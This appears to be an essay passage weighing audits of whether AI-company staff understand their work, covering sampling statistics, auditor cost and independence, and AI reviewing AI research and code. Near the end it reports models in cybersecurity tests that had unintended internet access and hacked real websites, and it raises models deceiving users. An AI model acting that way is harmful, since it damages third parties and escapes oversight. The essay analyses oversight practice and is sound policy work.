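Seventeen audits a quarter is a manageable number, but finding at least one failure is weak evidence that a company has a large problem rather than a small one. If 5% of a company's contributions would fail, there is still a 58% chance of at least one failure in 17 audits. The number of failures is more informative, since auditors should expect about four if 25% of contributions would fail and about one if 5% would. Seventeen passes in a row would be reassuring but not conclusive, because that would still happen about 5% of the time if 16% of contributions would fail.

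The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If auditors pass 40% of the teams that should fail, a true failure rate of 25% looks like 15%, and they need 29 audits instead of 17. The formula assumes, too, that failures are unrelated. In practice one overstretched team may account for most of them, and a random sample can easily miss that team. This is a good reason to choose some audits by warning signs, although those audits can't be used to estimate the company's overall failure rate.

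### Cramming, cost and fluent answers

Contributors might cram before the auditors question them. Short notice makes this harder, as do follow-up questions that nobody could rehearse. Cramming does some good, because a team that has studied its filter for two days understands it better, but the sample is supposed to represent all the unaudited work, which the team won't have studied. The auditors therefore try to establish what people understood when they approved the work. This is hard to do years later, as the FRC's interviews with audit partners show, but it should be much easier after a few weeks.

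A confident speaker may also hide a gap in their understanding, while someone who understands the work may freeze or struggle in a second language. Bodkin and colleagues tell auditors to allow time, repeat answers back and ignore fluency. Nobody has yet tried these audits at an AI company, so it is unknown whether auditors can do this reliably. In the proposed pilot, two auditors would grade separately, and the pilot would succeed on this point only if they agreed at least 90% of the time.

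The pilot would involve 22 audits over three months. It would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of company staff's, or about 45 hours and seven hours per audit. These figures exclude the auditors' initial training and the work of giving them access. This is a small amount of time for work that could affect a model's safety. The greater burden would come later, when the audits became binding and a failure could delay a release.

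Finding auditors may be harder than paying them, because they need to know as much as the people they examine, and most people with that knowledge work for AI companies. An outside firm that depends on an AI company for fees or access also has reason not to fail that company's teams. OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. This would solve part of the practical problem, but neither commitment includes testing what staff understand.

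### Whether being answerable makes people check

Most work would never be audited, so much of the benefit would have to come from people preparing for an audit that might not happen. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

This supports the idea, but the finding is about people who felt accountable, and a company can't produce that feeling just by announcing a policy. Paying people for accuracy may not help either, since it made no consistent difference to how many wrong figures they caught in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. An audit may be more persuasive than a bonus because people have to explain themselves to an expert in front of colleagues. But it could backfire if teams write their documents to satisfy auditors and give less attention to the system.

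US regulators already test nuclear reactor operators and pilots before licensing them. Those exams test whether someone can operate a machine that its designers understand well, whereas a comprehension audit tests whether someone understands one piece of new work. Balepur and colleagues came closer to an audit when they questioned students about the students' own web pages, and the answers revealed differences that the finished pages did not. But the experiment did not show that questioning people prevents faults.

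### Whether understanding makes the work better

Even a reliable audit is useful only if teams that understand their work build safer systems, and there is little direct evidence on whether they do. Bodkin and colleagues cite research in which broader participation in code review predicted fewer defects after release, but people can take part in a review without being able to explain the code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, human review declined without a rise in reverts.

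The second invented example shows that someone can understand their work without it being correct. An engineer gets an odd result when testing a new model, runs the test again on a different computer, gets a normal result and reports that one. She can list the likely causes of the odd result but admits she can't justify leaving it out. The team passes with recommendations because she understands the mistake once the auditor points it out. That fits the audit's purpose, but someone relying on the report to decide whether the model is safe would care more that the result may be wrong.

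The limited tier raises a larger doubt, because many safety claims are about a model's behaviour, and the audit can test only whether people understand how they built the model and what their tests measured. Nobody can fully explain why a large AI model behaves as it does, so auditors can't reasonably require a team to do so. A team might therefore explain its training code perfectly without knowing whether the resulting model will deceive its users.

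Developers' understanding of their tests still matters, because a misunderstood test can support a false claim about behaviour. According to thezvi, Anthropic ran cybersecurity tests in which models had unintended internet access, and three incidents involved hacking real websites. Anthropic found out only when trouble at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review. Nothing suggests that AI-written code was to blame, but an auditor who had asked the team to show how the test environment blocked the internet might have found the problem sooner.

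Understanding also matters when something breaks, as the Anthropic employee's remark and Shen and Tamkin's results on debugging suggest.

The pilot would measure whether auditors agree, how long audits take and whether staff say they changed their behaviour. It would not settle whether understanding makes the work better, because it would not measure whether audited teams ship fewer faults. To test that, a company would have to audit some teams and not others, then compare what went wrong.

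### Letting AI review AI

A company could instead accept that people can't keep up and have AI check AI's work. This already looks useful for code. Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier claude.ai incidents before the bugs reached users. Skilled engineers had written that code. A person who only glances at a change would probably do worse than the reviewer, and requiring a person to understand each change before release could delay every release, including safety improvements.

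Judging research seems to be harder for models than finding bugs. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling their scores, and the test uses only judgments they felt strongly confident about. On the resulting 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, chance could move the model's score by about ten points.

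Models also tend to be too generous. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models judge whether the methods in 1,099 real research proposals were sound, and found a persistent bias towards optimism. A reviewer with that bias is a poor choice for deciding whether a safety argument holds. AI-written drafts may also be persuasive. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI-written proposals with human papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success.

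Some evidence, however, suggests that AI's judgment is improving quickly. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. Its best model in November 2025 made a better choice than the researcher 51% of the time, and its best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. These figures don't show that AI has better judgment than researchers, because the human choice had room for improvement in every case and another Claude model was the judge.

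None of these tests measures quite what a safety reviewer does. Choosing the more promising of two proposals is different from checking whether a finished experiment supports its conclusion, and a model that is bad at one could be good at the other. TASTE also treats researchers' preferences as the right answer, although the proposal they rejected might have worked out better.

Bodkin and colleagues hold that AI review can help people but can't replace their understanding until someone has shown that AI review is adequate for safety. This position is cautious and reasonable, though human review has never been shown to be adequate either. In practice, a company can have an AI reviewer read every change and an auditor ask the people responsible what the AI found, what they did about it, and how they know what it tends to miss.

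Claude's review of the August risk report would be a good place for an auditor to start. Claude wrote that one part was too reassuring, and Anthropic agreed but published the report without addressing the point in more detail. The auditor could ask the people who approved that part what the full record contains and why they still think the rating is right.
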